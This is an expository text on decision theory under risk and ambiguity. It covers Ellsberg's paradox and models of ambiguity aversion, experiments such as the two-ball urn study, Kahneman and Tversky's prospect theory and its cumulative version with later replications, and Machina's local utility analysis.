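Ellsberg reported a large number of responses gathered "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and cited an almost identical experiment by John Chipman that supported him. Among his respondents, Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson said they would obey the axioms. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa violated them but felt guilty. Savage himself, who had corrected his answer to Allais's problem, wanted to keep his violation in Ellsberg's problem when Ellsberg last asked him.

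Conversations with colleagues are evidence that some people who understand the sure-thing principle, and have had time to think, still choose to violate it, but they can't establish how common ambiguity aversion is. Ellsberg also found that many people still wanted to bet on red from Urn II when it held 49 red balls and 51 black ones, so their preference for the urn with known proportions was more than a way of breaking ties.

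Ellsberg's explanation was that people consider how good their information is, as well as how good the outcomes are and how likely they seem. He imagined an American who has never heard of cricket. Ellsberg expected the American to obey the axioms when betting on the coin toss that decides who bats first, but would not have been surprised if the American broke them when forced to bet heavily on who wins the match.

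A defender of Savage can object that this counts the bad possibilities twice. The person's best estimate of the probabilities already accounts for them, so she should rely on that estimate alone. Ellsberg replied that she knows how little evidence the estimate rests on. She would bet on it when the stakes are small, but when they are high she also wants to know how badly she could do if it is wrong. He added that her caution does not lead her to choose options that are worse whatever happens. He included himself among such people and declined to call them irrational.

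Raiffa found that a person who may choose her colour can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to pick it. If 30 of the 100 balls in Urn I are red, her chance of winning is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.5, and it is 0.5 for every other mixture too. Someone who accepts this calculation has no reason to pay extra for Urn II. A person who still pays must either have overlooked the coin toss or think that tossing a coin before the draw doesn't protect her from an unfavourable mixture.

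*On rereading Savage* describes another case, in which a person makes both of Ellsberg's three-colour choices and a single draw settles them. Bets I and IV together pay exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so do II and III. Suppose she holds II and III, and would pay $5 to swap II for I and another $5 to swap III for IV. After both swaps she has spent $10 and holds the same $100 as before. *On rereading Savage* calls ambiguity aversion clearly irrational in this setting. However, a person who dislikes ambiguity will refuse to pay if she considers the bets together, because neither pair is ambiguous. If she did pay, her mistake would be valuing the bets one at a time, which is an arithmetic error whatever her attitude to ambiguity.

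### Three models

Ellsberg proposed a rule that gives each bet the score

ρ × est + (1 − ρ) × min.

Here est is the bet's expected utility under the person's best estimate of the probabilities, and min is its lowest expected utility under any probabilities she considers reasonable. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is her confidence in the estimate. In his illustration she estimates that there are 30 black balls but considers any number from 0 to 60 reasonable, and ρ is 1/4. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, bet II scores ¼ × ⅓ + ¾ × 0 = 1/12, below the 1/3 of bet I. Bet III scores ¼ × ⅔ + ¾ × ⅓ = 5/12, below the 2/3 of bet IV. If she sees some balls drawn and ρ rises to 3/4, the scores of bets II and III rise to 1/4 and 7/12. When ρ is 1, she maximises expected utility.

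In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a simpler rule, maxmin expected utility. The person has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one, and values a bet f at

V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s)U(f(s)),

where s runs over the states of the world, here the three colours. She works out the expected utility under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest. Suppose she is sure that the urn holds between 20 and 40 black balls. Bet II is worth 20/90, its value when there are 20. Bet III is worth 50/90, its value when there are 40 black balls and only 20 yellow ones. Each bet has its own worst case, which is why no single probability can reproduce her choices.

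Ellsberg's rule is a case of maxmin applied to a smaller set of probabilities. The person in his illustration chooses exactly as if the chance of black could lie anywhere between 1/12 and 7/12. If she applied maxmin to every possible mixture, bet II would be worth nothing to her, and she would give it up for any known chance of the prize, however small.

The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, lets the person have probabilities about the probabilities:

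V(f) = Σ μ(p) φ(Σ p(s)U(f(s))).

The inner sum is the bet's expected utility if p is the true distribution, and μ(p) is the probability she assigns to p being true. The function φ represents her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, only the average chance of winning matters, as in Savage's theory. If it flattens out as it rises, as a square root does, she prefers a known chance to a spread of possible chances with the same average. If it grows steeper, she seeks ambiguity.

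If φ is the square root and she thinks the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, bet II has a 2/3 or 0 chance of winning, so its V is ½√(2/3) + ½√0 ≈ 0.41. Bet I has a 1/3 chance of winning in either case, so its V is √(1/3) ≈ 0.58. Squaring V gives the known chance of winning that she finds as good as the bet, which is 1/6 for bet II. The next table lists these known chances for all the bets under the same assumptions.

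| Bet | Ellsberg's rule | Maxmin | Smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| II: black | 8% | 22% | 17% |
| III: red or yellow | 42% | 56% | 62% |
| IV: black or yellow | 67% | 67% | 67% |

All three models can produce Ellsberg's choices, but from different beliefs. Suppose somebody finds a bet on red from Urn I as good as a known 30% chance. She might use maxmin and think that at least 30 balls are red. She might follow Ellsberg's rule with an estimate of 50 red balls, no mixture ruled out, and ρ = 0.6. Or she might hold a symmetric belief about the urn and have a strongly concave φ. An observer can't learn what she believes from this one answer, though other bets may help. Machina later devised urn problems that cause trouble for both maxmin and the smooth model.

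### How common is ambiguity aversion?

*Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) notes that many repetitions of the two-urn experiment have confirmed the preference for the known urn, and cites a review by Oechssler and Roomets of 39 experimental studies of Ellsberg's problems. Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, measured the strength of this preference in an online sample of 708 Americans, representative in age and gender. They offered participants $3 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball. The average certainty equivalent of this bet was 118 cents with the known urn and 106 cents with the unknown one.

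Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, let participants choose which events to bet on and got very different results. A large majority were neutral towards ambiguity, many others were incoherent, and only a few were averse or attracted to it. Letting people choose matters because somebody who suspects the experimenter of rigging the urn against her colour has a good reason to avoid that urn. Her choice would then reveal a belief about the experimenter rather than a taste or an error.

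Suspicion is probably not the whole explanation. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) also let participants pick their own colour, before telling them anything about the task, and still found ambiguity aversion in the standard problem. They tested more than 500 people with bags of 100 coloured chips. Each person faced only one kind of bet. Some could win €20, some could lose €20 from money they had received at the start, and others faced a mix of gains and losses. The bags held at most two colours, which suggests a 50% chance for each, or at most ten, which suggests 10%. Participants first chose between the ambiguous bet and a bet with the matching known chance, then between the ambiguous bet and bets with nine different known chances.

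Trautmann and van de Kuilen's survey of earlier experiments, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), had led Kocher and colleagues to expect a fourfold pattern:

| | Chance around 50% | Chance around 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | aversion | seeking |
| Losses | seeking | aversion |

Kocher and colleagues confirmed ambiguity aversion for gains with about a 50% chance. For losses or smaller chances, they found neutrality or ambiguity seeking, so even the aversion to unlikely ambiguous losses did not appear. A general dislike of unknown odds cannot explain these results. Ellsberg's standard problem happens to use the kind of bet for which aversion is most common.

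The sizes of the effects also make it hard to interpret the answers as beliefs. According to Kocher and colleagues, some earlier studies found that people treat an ambiguous 50% chance of a gain like a known chance of about 30%, and an ambiguous 10% chance like a known 20%. If a person treats every colour this way, her "probabilities" add up to 60% with two colours and 200% with ten. She may have a taste for ambiguity that changes with the odds. Or she may have only a vague sense of how likely an unknown event is and give too similar an answer in both cases, which would be closer to a misjudgement.

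Attitudes to ambiguity also depend on how the choice is presented. In *Ellsberg's Hidden Paradox*, Crockett, Izhakian and Jamison found ambiguity aversion for likely gains and weak ambiguity seeking for unlikely ones in both of Ellsberg's set-ups, but both attitudes were much weaker with the three-colour urn than with two urns. A stable preference for known odds should not depend so heavily on how the experimenter arranges the balls. *Ambiguity attitudes* reports limited and mixed evidence on whether these measurements predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

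### Ambiguity and compound lotteries

The smooth model treats Urn I as a two-stage lottery in which chance determines first the contents of the urn and then which ball is drawn. Someone who combined the two stages into a single probability of winning would be indifferent to ambiguity. If people also undervalue two-stage lotteries with fully known odds, their apparent dislike of unknown odds may really be difficulty reasoning about two stages.

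In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) supplemented Ellsberg's urns with urns whose contents depended on a lottery with known odds. He found that attitudes to ambiguity and to compound lotteries were "tightly associated". One group of participants treated a compound lottery like the equivalent simple one and were neutral towards ambiguity, as Savage's theory requires. Two other groups departed from the theory on both counts, in ways that matched different models of ambiguity.

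The association could mean that people are ambiguity averse because they miscalculate the overall probabilities, or that they can calculate them but dislike a spread of possible chances, even when they know how likely each one is. Later experiments give some support to the second reading, at least for some people. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido found a much weaker association than Halevy's. Most of their ambiguity-neutral participants failed to reduce compound lotteries to simple ones, so this failure does not always produce ambiguity aversion. Almost a quarter of those who did reduce them were still not ambiguity neutral. All of these were among the more quantitatively sophisticated participants, so miscalculation is unlikely to explain their attitude to ambiguity.

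*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) offers similar evidence. Most of its participants, who were students and policy makers, correctly reduced compound lotteries with known odds when the numbers were simple enough. The association with ambiguity was much stronger when the odds of one stage were a matter of judgement than when they were objective. People may be unwilling to multiply a known probability by their own guess even if they can multiply two known probabilities.

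### Two balls from the same urn

Avoiding Urn I can be reasonable because the urn might be a bad one. Jabarian and Lazarus designed a bet for which no bad urn exists. A participant draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, puts it back, draws again, and wins $3 if the two colours match. If a fraction q of the balls is red, the chance of winning is

q² + (1 − q)² = ½ + 2(q − ½)².

The second term is a square, so the chance is never below one half. It equals one half only if the urn is evenly split; if a third of the balls are red, it is 5/9. A participant who knows nothing about the urn therefore has at least as good a chance of winning as in a 50–50 bet.

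None of the models above allows a person to prefer the 50–50 bet to the two-ball bet on the unknown urn. Under maxmin, the worst possible urn still gives a one-half chance of winning. The smooth model averages values that are all at least φ(½), and Ellsberg's rule combines two numbers that are both at least one half. Yet 54.9% of participants put a higher value on the 50–50 bet, a single draw from an urn they knew to be evenly split. They valued that bet at 118 cents on average and the two-ball bet at 101 cents.

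About half of this gap is not due to ambiguity. Jabarian and Lazarus also asked participants to value a bet on two balls drawn from the evenly split urn, a bet with exactly a one-half chance of winning, and the average value was about 110 cents. So the two-ball format lowered valuations by about 8.5 cents even when participants knew the urn's contents, and hiding the contents lowered them by about as much again. The first drop must come from misjudging the odds or disliking a complicated bet, so only the second could come from a dislike of ambiguity.

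To find out whether people understood the bet, Jabarian and Lazarus gave 179 of the participants some information about the unknown urn. These participants valued the two-ball bet at 99 cents when 40 to 60 of the 100 balls were red, 132 cents when 60 to 100 were, and 208 cents when 95 to 100 were. They evidently saw that an uneven urn is better. The gap between the 50–50 bet and the two-ball bet on the unknown urn was no smaller in this group than among the other participants, so Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that a lack of understanding is not the main cause of the gap.

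That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Everyone who heard that at least 95 balls were red knew which colour to hope for, and could value the bet highly just by picturing two red balls. To see the advantage of the fully unknown urn, a person must realise that an excess of either colour helps her, even though she doesn't know which colour is in excess. Also, only half of the 179 people answered the informative questions first, but the comparison included all 179. Given the margin of error, answering those questions first could have reduced the gap by around 10 cents without the test detecting it.

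A false belief about the draws could also explain the result. If participants imagined two separate urns with unrelated contents, one might be mostly red and the other mostly blue, and the chance of a match could fall far below one half. Avoiding the bet would then be ordinary ambiguity aversion applied to the wrong problem. Jabarian and Lazarus also offered 192 participants a bet that did use two separate unknown urns. The participants valued it within 2 cents of the bet on a single urn, as we would expect if people don't distinguish the two cases.

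Another result suggests that at least some participants were not valuing bets by their odds. If one ball comes from the unknown urn and the other from the evenly split urn, the chance of a match is one half, because half of the balls in the known urn match whichever colour is drawn from the unknown one. Participants still valued this bet about 11 cents below the one with both balls from the known urn. They may dislike any bet that involves an unknown urn, or they may not have noticed that the known urn removes the ambiguity.

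Ellsberg's defence does not cover these choices, because he distinguished caution from picking an option that is worse whatever happens. Jabarian and Lazarus suggest testing for the false belief by telling participants that at least 95 of the 100 balls have the same colour, but not which colour. Participants who picture one urn will see that they are very likely to win, while those who picture two separate urns will think their chances are close to even.

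## Kahneman and Tversky's choice problems and prospect theory

Ellsberg's evidence came mainly from conversations with colleagues. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave students and university staff many written problems and built a theory to explain their answers. The problems offered hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds, when a typical family took home about 3,000 a month. Respondents in Stockholm and Michigan answered similarly.

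One pair of problems was a scaled-down version of Allais's. Of 72 respondents, 82% preferred a certain 2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Kahneman and Tversky then took a 66% chance of 2,400 away from both options, and 83% preferred the remaining 33% chance of 2,500 to the 34% chance of 2,400. At least 61% of respondents violated independence by choosing with the majority both times.

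The same thing happened with holidays. Most people (78%) preferred a guaranteed week in England to a 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy, but 67% preferred a 5% chance of the three-week tour to a 10% chance of the week in England. Kahneman and Tversky called the extra weight people give to a sure outcome the certainty effect.

### Gains and losses

Kahneman and Tversky then turned the gains into losses. The table shows how many people chose the option with 3,000, first for gains and then for losses.

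| Options | Chose 3,000 (gains) | Chose 3,000 (losses) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain, or 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% | 8% |
| 25% chance of 3,000, or 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% | 58% |
| 90% chance of 3,000, or 45% chance of 6,000 | 86% | 8% |
| 0.2% chance of 3,000, or 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 27% | 70% |

The majority switches sides in every row, although the 58% is too close to an even split to mean much by itself. Kahneman and Tversky called this switch the reflection effect. The effect rules out one simple explanation of the first row, that people like certainty and will give up some money on average to get it. The sure loss of 3,000 is smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3,200, yet 92% took the gamble.

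Kahneman and Tversky used a question about insurance to challenge the usual explanation of caution, a utility function that flattens out as wealth rises. They asked 95 Stanford students to imagine a policy that they found only just worth buying. The company then offers another policy at half the premium. If damage occurs, there is an even chance that the customer pays the other half and gets full cover, and an even chance that she gets her money back and bears the loss herself. Eighty percent of the students said they would not buy the second policy.

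An expected-utility maximiser who dislikes risk should say yes. Let p be the chance of damage, and set the utility of an uninsured loss at 0 and the utility of having neither a loss nor a premium at 1. Going without insurance then has an expected utility of 1 − p, so paying the full premium must also have a utility of 1 − p. Because the utility function flattens out, paying half the premium has a utility of at least 1 − p/2. The new policy is therefore worth at least

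(p/2)(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − p/2) = 1 − p,

which is as much as the old one. The students evidently valued removing the last half of a risk more than removing the first half, and no curve over wealth can express that.

### Ignoring what the options share

Another problem described a two-stage game. There is a 75% chance that the game ends at once with nothing. Otherwise the player gets her choice of 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, which she must make before the game starts. Overall she is choosing between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky had described those odds directly, 65% chose the 4,000. In the two-stage version, 78% of 141 people chose the 3,000.

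People seem to have ignored the first stage because it was the same for both options, a tendency Kahneman and Tversky called the isolation effect. Under the independence axiom, people should ignore whatever two options share. But these respondents did so only when the description separated out the shared part, so their ranking of the same final odds changed with the wording.

Respondents also ignored money that was common to both options. One group imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were therefore choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group, 84% chose the certain option, compared with 31% in the second.

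### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, described a disease expected to kill 600 people and asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
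|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved: 72% | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die: 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so the two rows describe the same programmes. The share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points. If the groups were alike, at least half of the people would have answered the other version differently.

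The disease problem is worse for expected-utility theory than a violation of independence. Someone who gives Allais's answers still has a ranking of lotteries, which Allais could defend as reasonable. But someone who sides with both majorities prefers the certain option to the gamble in one version of the problem and the gamble to the certain option in the other. No function of outcomes and probabilities can represent both preferences, because it would have to give the same lottery two different scores. An observer who wants to know which programme this person prefers gets two answers, and the choices don't show which to use.

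Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about lotteries, so they implicitly assume that the way a lottery is described doesn't affect preferences. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call this assumption invariance. They consider invariance and dominance essential to rational choice, but say that transitivity is open to question and that many theorists have already rejected independence.

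The two wordings may not be quite equivalent, since a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, with the other 400 still in doubt. But wording also affects people's choices when the statistics leave less room for interpretation. In a study of lung cancer treatment choices by McNeil and colleagues, 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when they read how many patients in every 100 were alive at each stage, and 44% did when they read how many had died. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

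Another of the 1981 problems makes the cost of such choices plain. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, which is better whatever happens, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined amounts, all of them chose the better combination.

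Those 86 answers suggest that people avoid the worse combination when they can see that it is worse. The disease problem is less clear. Tversky and Kahneman sometimes showed both versions to the same people and discussed the conflict with them. Many still wanted to be cautious when the outcomes were described as lives saved and to take the risk when they were described as lives lost, but they also wanted their answers to be consistent. Tversky and Kahneman compared such cases to visual illusions, which look the same even after someone has measured the lines.

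### The 1979 theory

Prospect theory divides a choice into two phases. First the person simplifies the options, for instance by rounding numbers or dropping what they share. Then she gives each option a score and chooses the one with the higher score.

In prospect theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. This is usually what they have now, but it can also be what they expected to have. An unexpected tax deduction from a pay cheque feels like a loss, even though the cheque still makes the person richer. Someone who has just lost 2,000 and hasn't got used to it may see a sure gain of 1,000 as leaving them with a loss of 1,000, and so prefer an even chance of winning back the full 2,000.

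A value function v then gives each gain or loss a number, with v(0) = 0. The function gets flatter further from the reference point in both directions, so the step from 100 to 200 matters more than the step from 1,100 to 1,200. This makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky inferred this because most people dislike an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, and dislike it more as the amount grows.

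Finally, the person multiplies each value by a decision weight w(p) instead of by the probability p. For a lottery that pays x with probability p, y with probability q, and otherwise nothing, the score is

V = w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y).

The weights are too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones. In one problem, 72% preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 to a certain gain of 5, as people do when they buy lottery tickets. In another, 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000, as people do when they buy insurance. The weights also change fastest near 0 and 1. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated this with Richard Zeckhauser's example of a person forced to play Russian roulette. Most people feel they would pay much more to remove the only bullet from the gun than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three, though either purchase lowers the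 probability of death by 1/6.

A decision weight measures how much a probability counts in a person's choice, which can differ from how likely she believes the outcome to be. She may know that a coin has an even chance of landing heads and still give that chance a weight of 0.42 when she decides how much to bet. Telling her the odds would not change her choice, because she already knows them.

### Dominated lotteries

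If each probability gets its own weight, splitting a lottery's prizes can raise its value. Suppose a person gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19 and a 20% chance a weight of 0.26. A 20% chance of $100 then scores 0.26 × v(100). A lottery with a 10% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $99 scores close to 0.38 × v(100), because the two prizes are almost equal. The second lottery scores much higher, although the first stochastically dominates it.

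Kahneman and Tversky showed that this problem arises for any weights that are not essentially proportional to probability. To solve it, they assumed that people notice and reject a dominated option before they calculate any scores. But that works only when a person sees the two lotteries together. If she values a certain $25 at 0.30 × v(100), she will prefer the worse lottery to the $25, and the $25 to the better lottery. When she compares the lotteries directly, she will prefer the better one, so her preferences form a cycle.

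Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, solved the problem with an idea from the economists John Quiggin and David Schmeidler. In this version, cumulative prospect theory, an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the other outcomes as well as on its probability. For gains,

weight of x = w(chance of x or better) − w(chance of better than x).

In the example, the $100 prize keeps its weight of 0.19, but the $99 prize gets only 0.26 − 0.19 = 0.07. The lottery's value is now slightly less than 0.26 × v(100), as it should be. For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome instead of the best.

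Rearranging the sum shows why this always works. If the possible gains are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ and x₀ = 0, the score is

V = Σ w(chance of at least xᵢ) × [v(xᵢ) − v(xᵢ₋₁)].

A dominating lottery gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level, so none of the terms can be smaller.

The repair also removed a prediction that had been right. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman had offered 124 people these two lotteries, and one participant in ten played for real money:

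| | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| C | 6% win $45, 1% win $30, 90% nothing, 3% lose $15 |
| D | 7% win $45, 90% nothing, 1% lose $10, 2% lose $15 |

D dominates C, but 58% chose C. When Tversky and Kahneman split up the percentages so that people could compare the lotteries by marble colour, all 88 respondents chose the better one. The 1979 weights can explain why people choose C when the dominance is hard to see, but the 1992 weights cannot, as Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged.

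### Putting numbers to the theory

To measure the functions, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between lotteries and lists of sure amounts in three separate sessions. These are the median certainty equivalents for a chance of winning or losing $100:

| Chance | Win $100 | Lose $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | −$8 |
| 50% | $36 | −$42 |
| 95% | $78 | −$84 |

The students took risks for unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoided them for likely gains and unlikely losses. Individually, 22 of the 25 showed all four tendencies. The stakes were hypothetical, but Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in Beijing in which participants earned about three times their monthly income in one session. Even with these stakes, participants valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. Kachelmeier and Shehata asked for selling prices, which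 tend to be higher than values inferred from choices, so this figure may be somewhat too large.

Tversky and Kahneman summarised the students' answers with these formulas:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

The four numbers are medians across the students. With γ = 1 the weight would equal the probability. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.06, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 99% chance 0.91.

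The formulas reproduce the common-ratio effect in Kahneman and Tversky's original problem. The scores in the table use unrounded weights.

| Option | Value of prize | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1,148 | 1 | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 1,478 | 0.607 | 898 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 1,148 | 0.291 | 334 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 1,478 | 0.261 | 386 |

The formulas give a higher value to the certain 3,000 in the first comparison and to the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second. Going from certainty to 80% multiplies the weight by 0.61, while going from 25% to 20% multiplies it by 0.90. The value of 3,000 is 0.78 times that of 4,000, so the lower weight outweighs the larger prize in the first comparison but not in the second. Under expected utility, both steps would multiply the weight by 0.8. For losses, the formulas reverse both choices, as in the reflection effect.

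The figure of 2.25 for loss aversion is based on bets with an even chance of winning or losing. The median student wanted a possible gain of $61 to accept a possible loss of $25, and $202 to accept a possible loss of $100. The reference point also matters. When the possible loss in an even-chance bet rose from $20 to $50, students wanted the possible gain to rise by $62 to compensate. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to every amount, so that no outcome was a loss, students wanted only $29 more to compensate for the same $30 reduction. A utility function over total wealth would have to curve implausibly sharply to explain this difference.

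The parameters are only a rough summary. Used together, they imply that a person would want $274, not $202, to accept an even chance of losing $100. They also give the wrong prediction for Allais's lotteries. With prizes of one and five million dollars, B scores about 49% higher than A, so the formulas predict that people will choose B. The students' prizes went no higher than $400, and a function fitted to those amounts may be badly wrong for prizes in the millions.

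### Do the results hold up?

In 2020 an international team published a replication of 17 of the 1979 problems with 4,098 participants in 19 countries and 13 languages. The researchers converted the sums into current local money and gave every participant all the problems. In the pooled data from all countries, 94% of the problems gave the original result. Kahneman and Tversky had based their argument on 13 contrasts between problems, and 12 of these also replicated. In one problem where a clear majority had originally chosen the same option, participants split almost evenly.

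Counting each problem in each country separately, 81% of the results replicated, and 77% of the effects were smaller than the original ones. The replication rate varied more between problems (15% to 100%) than between countries (69% to 94%). The replication makes it very unlikely that the 1979 answers were due to chance or peculiar to one place. But it used Kahneman and Tversky's own problems, so it doesn't address the objection that such effects depend heavily on which probabilities the experimenter chooses.

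Researchers agree much less about the parameters. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) collected 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. On average, the value function flattens out as gains and losses grow, and people respond too little to differences in probability. The average value function for gains is close to x^0.67, considerably more curved than the 1992 estimate. Their analysis leaves out loss aversion.

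Imai and colleagues also predicted what a new study would find. They were 99% sure that it would show too little sensitivity to probability, but could not predict the size of this effect with much precision. The many study features they considered explained only about a fifth of the variation in the two probability-weighting parameters, and half of the variation in the curvature of the value function. The best predictor was the experimenters' method of eliciting people's attitudes, which should make no difference if the parameters describe stable preferences.

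Individuals also vary a great deal. In the 1992 experiment, one student took the risk in only 16% of the choices with unlikely gains, while more than half of the others always took it. When students valued the same lottery in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. Students who were more cautious than others about likely gains tended to take slightly more risks with likely losses, and were about as cautious as others about unlikely losses, so a single "risk aversion" score would not describe them. Using the published averages to correct one person's measured utilities will probably shift them in the right direction, but perhaps by far too much or too little.

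### Testing rank dependence

None of the evidence so far directly tests what the 1992 version of the theory added. Lotteries with a single prize, like those in the common-ratio problem, have the same value in that version as in the original. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) therefore used lotteries with three outcomes in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*.

They raised one prize slightly and measured how far another had to fall to leave the person indifferent. This "equalizing reduction" depends on the relative weights of the two prizes. They then changed the third prize so that the ranking changed while all the probabilities stayed the same. Suppose, for example, that the probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%. With the 1992 parameters, one of the 30% prizes has a weight of 0.32 if it is the best of the three, but only 0.16 if the 40% prize is better and the other 30% prize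 is worse. When the 40% prize drops from above this middle prize to just below it, the weight of the 30% prize should almost double while the weight of the lowest prize stays the same, so the equalizing reduction should almost double too.

Bernheim and Sprenger found no such change. In an earlier draft, *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2019), their estimates of the change in relative weights ranged from −3% to +3%. If cumulative prospect theory is right, the weights must then be almost proportional to probability, because only then would rank make no difference. But when Bernheim and Sprenger changed the probabilities instead of the ranks, they found that the weights were far from proportional. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger argue in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* (2022) that cumulative prospect theory cannot account for both results.

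A defender of the theory could reply that the participants simplified the task. Both lotteries in each comparison contain the same third prize with the same probability, and Kahneman and Tversky had already found that people drop what two options share, which they called the isolation effect. Someone who ignores the third prize will not notice that its rank has changed. Her answers would show no effect of rank, even if rank affects how she values a lottery when she considers all three prizes. But this reply makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher would need to know in advance when people will simplify. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that the 1992 formula would be accurate in detail, and suspected that the weights might also depend on the wording and on the number and spacing of the outcomes.

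Going back to the 1979 weights doesn't solve the problem either. Those weights don't depend on rank, but they imply that people will value a lottery more when its prizes are split into slightly different amounts. This would cause violations of dominance, which Bernheim and Sprenger did not find. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike complexity, so a lottery becomes less appealing as the number of possible outcomes grows. The certainty effect would then be a special case, since a sure amount is the simplest lottery. Ryan Oprea's experiments suggest a similar explanation, since he reproduced the usual insensitivity to probability in equally complicated tasks that involved no risk.

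## Machina's expected utility without the independence axiom

Prospect theory replaces expected utility with a new formula. In *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (1982), the American economist Mark Machina instead argued that the basic concepts, tools and results of expected utility theory do not depend on the independence axiom. They follow from a much weaker assumption, that a person's preferences change smoothly as the probabilities change.

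Machina keeps completeness and transitivity, so a person still has a score V for every lottery and prefers the lottery with the higher score. He drops independence, so V need no longer be linear in the probabilities. This is a smaller change than dropping either of the other two axioms, which would break with the whole theory of choice.

### A flat approximation at every lottery

We can picture V as the height of a surface above the triangle diagram. Under expected utility, the surface is a tilted plane, so its contour lines, which are the indifference curves, are straight and parallel. Machina allows the surface to curve but not to crease. A smooth surface is almost flat near any point, and a flat surface represents an expected-utility ranking, so near any given lottery the person behaves almost exactly like an expected-utility maximiser.

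Suppose a lottery gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and the probabilities change by small amounts Δ₁, …, Δₙ, which add up to zero. To a first approximation, V changes by

Σ Δᵢ × ∂V/∂pᵢ.

An expected-utility maximiser with utilities U(xᵢ) would judge the same change by Σ Δᵢ × U(xᵢ). The derivative ∂V/∂pᵢ takes the place of U(xᵢ) in this sum, so Machina calls it the local utility of xᵢ. He writes the local utility function as U(x; F), where F is the lottery at which we take the derivative. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of an ordinary utility function. An expected-utility maximiser has the same local utility function at every lottery, while other people may have a different one at each.

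### Allais's choices from a curved surface

The simplest step beyond a linear formula is a quadratic one. Machina discusses the form

V(F) = ∫R dF + ½(∫S dF)²,

where R and S each attach a number to every outcome, and ∫R dF and ∫S dF are their averages over the lottery. For Allais's prizes, let R be 0 for nothing, 1 for $1M and 1.15 for $5M, and let S be 0 for nothing and 1 for either prize. The average of S is then simply the chance of winning something, which we can call s. This person values the prizes themselves and also adds ½s² for the chance of not leaving empty-handed.

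| Lottery | Average of R | s | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $1M for certain | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.500 |
| B: 10% $5M, 89% $1M | 1.005 | 0.99 | 1.495 |
| C: 11% $1M | 0.110 | 0.11 | 0.116 |
| D: 10% $5M | 0.115 | 0.10 | 0.120 |

She chooses A and D, and a single score accounts for both choices.

Differentiating V gives her local utility function, U(x; F) = R(x) + S(x) × s. At lottery A, where s = 1, the local utilities of $0, $1M and $5M are 0, 2 and 2.15. At lottery C, where s = 0.11, they are 0, 1.11 and 1.26.

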